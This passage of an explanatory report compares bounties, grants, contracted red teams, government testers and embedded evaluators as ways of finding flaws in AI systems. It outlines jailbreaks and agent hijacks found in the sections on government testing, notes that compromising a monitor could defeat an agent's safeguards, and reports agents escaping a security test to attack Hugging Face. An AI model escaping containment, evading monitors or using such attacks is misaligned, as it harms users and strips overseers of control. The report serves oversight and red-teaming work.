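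In late 2024, Kucenko and colleagues searched for programs that paid outsiders to find bias in AI systems. They found five, including Twitter's, all short contests run by American organizations. The prize pools they could confirm ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. These are small sums for a group of harms that made up about a quarter of the incidents Piao and colleagues studied, though Kucenko's search doesn't count academics or employees who work on bias.

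Contests suit people who can risk weeks of unpaid work. A hospital receptionist might notice that the appointment chatbot often misunderstands patients with a certain accent, which its developers don't know. But she is unlikely to spend six weeks of evenings preparing an entry that will probably win nothing. A contract would pay her for those evenings. AJL similarly wants programs to recruit community advocates and people outside computer science, and warns that pay for finding vulnerabilities is either nonexistent, uncertain or incomplete.

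AJL also criticized Twitter for awarding more points to harms that affected more people, which gave entrants less reason to look for harms to small groups. A sponsor can contract someone to look for those harms.

### Grants from Google and OpenAI

A year after it began paying for reports of AI flaws, Google said it would give grants to selected researchers to explore kinds of flaw that its bounty excluded, including jailbreaks. Google wanted to learn how to grade and deduplicate jailbreaks, and a grant suits that aim because the answer wouldn't be a bug that someone could report.

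Google didn't announce how much it would spend or whom it would fund, and it didn't promise to change its scope. When it opened its separate AI program in October 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks. So if the grants produced workable rules for grading and deduplicating jailbreaks, Google had not adopted them for its public program a year later. The work may have helped in ways outsiders can't see, such as by giving Google's engineers better examples for training models.

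In 2015, Google began offering vulnerability research grants of up to $3,133.70, paid before the research started. Grantees kept the money if they found nothing, and could still claim an ordinary bounty if they found something. One early grantee, Kamil Hismatullin, discovered that he could delete any video on YouTube by changing a value in a request, and Google paid him another $5,000. The flaw was serious, but it was the same kind of mistake as the numbered conversations, and the ordinary bounty already covered it. Paying in advance allows a researcher to attempt something harder but doesn't require it.

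OpenAI launched a $1 million cybersecurity grant program in June 2023, offering money or credits for its models in increments of $10,000. By March 2025, it had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, on subjects including prompt injection, secure code and automated defenses. The work on defenses is the most important here because a grant could pay someone to build and test a redesigned email assistant, which no bounty would fund.

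OpenAI's summary of the program counted applications and projects but not the products that changed as a result, so it can't show whether a $10,000 grant achieved more than $10,000 in bounties. OpenAI turned down more than 97% of the applications, which shows how selective grants can be.

### Outside red teams on contract

A company that wants a particular product tested before release can hire a red team. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which opened in September 2023, is a standing pool of outside experts. OpenAI chooses members for each project and pays them for taking part. It warns them that projects often come with secrecy agreements, though members can still publish their other research. Because OpenAI decides what they test and when, an expert on medical advice may never get to examine the chatbot feature that worries her most.

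However, a hired team can criticize a design without having to demonstrate a bug. FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a user's behalf, for 40 hours and found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. FAR.AI also pointed out that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so the whole defense might fail if an attacker compromised the monitor. A typical bounty would pay little or nothing for that observation. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI's response to its red team's results "redefined entire segments" of the agent's architecture, but this describes the response to all the testing and doesn't establish that FAR.AI's criticism caused any particular change.

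Timing also limits what a hired team can find. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company may have used the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which outsiders can't learn by questioning a chatbot.

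### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Government agencies have had earlier and deeper access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with both companies. The testers work for their governments rather than for bounties, so taxpayers bear most of the cost when a search finds nothing.

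In September 2025, both companies published accounts of what the agencies had found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI discovered in ChatGPT Agent. The testers at first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work they found they could combine the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time. It let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

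A bounty hunter might well have stopped after the first stage. She would have had two flaws with no demonstrated impact, and any further work might have gone unpaid. The CAISI team was able to continue, and it had the specialists in both conventional security and AI that the attack required.

The British agency spent the summer of 2025 looking for universal jailbreaks that would get biological weapons information out of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the agency's team unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed its safeguards between rounds of attack.

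Anthropic gave both agencies similar access. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defenses. They could also see how Anthropic's filters scored each attempt, so they knew when they were getting closer.

The table sorts the main findings by what the company changed.

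| Finding | Company's response | Extent of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed them within a business day | Individual flaws |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | OpenAI corrected settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained filters | Parts of the existing system |
| False notes claiming that a person had reviewed the text got it past Anthropic's filters | Anthropic patched the weakness | Individual flaw |
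| Harmful requests written in ciphers or with substituted characters | Anthropic improved detection of disguised text | A group of attacks, with no redesign reported |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful exchange | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | The design |

Only the last finding clearly led to a new design. Anthropic says it "fundamentally" restructured the safeguards to address the underlying type of vulnerability instead of patching one exploit. But the redesign changed the filters around the model, not the model itself, so an attacker who got past them could still get the forbidden answers. OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT Agent likewise closed a route to the user's accounts but didn't stop the agent from mistaking other people's text for instructions.

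Anthropic didn't describe the new structure in that post. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that adversarial testing in general led to the later switch to a single filter for requests and answers. The government's jailbreak may therefore have contributed to that change too, though bounty participants might have prompted it without that jailbreak.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in making the testing and their response look good. The agencies have backed the accounts in general terms. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the British agency had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, the US standards body that houses CAISI, credits its research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. OpenAI also reports that the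 British agency considered its safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and developing one triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

The testers' special access makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for real attackers to find, because attackers can't see a monitor's reasoning and get banned. Access therefore helps testers find more flaws per hour, but some of those flaws matter less than the ones outsiders find without help, so the testers' total of more than a dozen reports can't be compared directly with the number of reports from a bounty.

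Governments also choose which risks to work on. The agencies concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where their staff have expertise and sometimes secret information. They are unlikely to work on everyday errors, such as a chatbot inventing opening times. Political priorities may also shift. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* notes that both agencies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and that some experts feared their governments were losing interest in technical safeguards.

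### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose earlier in development. Bounties for released products could not have caught it either. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar pledge. On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

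OpenAI had already run a small trial between July 21 and August 11, in which METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

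On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations.

| Organization | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | It covers one training run |
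| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behavior such as deception | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this criticism rests on the published terms.

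Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that evaluators need such conversations to find their blind spots, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

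Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute might make other employees hesitate to point an evaluator to an embarrassing file.

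The terms are still better than those of the summer trial on disclosure. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their summary. Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo Research for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

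In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but says the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. As of late November, Transluce's six weeks had not begun, so it was too early to judge the program by its findings. Anthropic appeared to be behind OpenAI in carrying out the idea, according to 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report.

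### The price of depending on a sponsor

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the trial, only computing power, equipment and a place to work. But it hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce can see. An evaluator in that position has a reason to keep the relationship friendly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as facing a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

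Paying evaluators from a common fund, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreak bounties, would remove some of the pressure, but it wouldn't be enough on its own because the companies would still control access. Bounties have this problem too. AJL found that the platforms' business models tend to make them favor the companies that hire them, for example when deciding whether a researcher may publish her report.

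A sponsor that pays in advance has to guess who will do good work, and the easiest guide is a good track record. Choosing this way lowers the risk of paying for searches that find nothing, but it excludes people without a track record, such as an unknown chemist or a hospital receptionist. It also makes grants look more effective than they are. If a company gives grants to its ten best bounty hunters and they find ten serious flaws, they might have found eight of them without the grants.

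A small group may also miss things that a crowd would notice. Suppose each of six embedded evaluators has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, and each of 400 outsiders has a 0.5% chance. If they search independently, the six will find it 47% of the time and the 400 will find it 87% of the time. But the outsiders cannot find a flaw in a model that the company uses only internally. OpenAI could not let 400 strangers read its training records, so for such flaws the realistic alternative to six evaluators is the company's own staff.

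Restrictions on publication matter more as access becomes deeper, because the evaluators who can see the most are the least free to warn others. Guan could publish his attacks on the coding agents even after the companies paid him. Transluce's full report on OpenAI's internal models will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on it, but other developers with the same problem won't be able to read it.

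### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who can join | What they may publish | Flaws it can reach | Best evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | First valid report of a flaw in scope | Almost anyone | Usually the details, after a fix or delay | Reproducible flaws in released products | Google received more top-tier bugs after raising rewards |
| Invited program | A successful attack on a set target | Approved applicants | Often nothing without permission | Jailbreaks, including of unreleased filters | Anthropic redesigned its filters over several rounds |
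| Grant | Approval of a person or project | Applicants the sponsor selects | Depends on the grant | Anything the sponsor will fund, including defenses | Single cases, such as the YouTube flaw |
| Retainer or contract | Time spent or work delivered | Experts the company selects | Often nothing without permission | Whatever the company assigns, including designs | FAR.AI's criticism of ChatGPT Agent's monitoring |
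| Partnership | Usually no payment from the company; governments or nonprofits pay their own staff | A few institutions | Conclusions, with possible redactions | Safeguards, training and internal models | Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testing |

The entries in the last column differ greatly in quality. Only the one for bounties comes from a statistical study. The entries for partnerships and contracts describe single episodes reported by companies or journalists.

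No study appears to give similar researchers the same target and pay some by the flaw and others for their time. Wang and colleagues excluded bugs that came from grants before measuring the effect of higher rewards. Kucenko and colleagues found five publications on bias bounties, consisting of proposals, reviews, a workshop and an algorithm, but none makes this comparison. Anthropic says public bounties bring many varied reports while expert teams find subtler attacks. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures, and its expert teams also had far better access.

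Google could compare its jailbreak grants with bounties by randomly giving half of the qualified applicants a grant and offering the other half a bounty with the same expected cost. But the most valuable flaws are rare. If 5% of the bounty group and 10% of the grant group found an architectural flaw, the study would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For comparison, OpenAI funded 28 projects in almost two years. A company that wanted a quicker answer could ask engineers to score every report for what it taught them about the design, without telling them whether the researcher was paid through a grant or a bounty.
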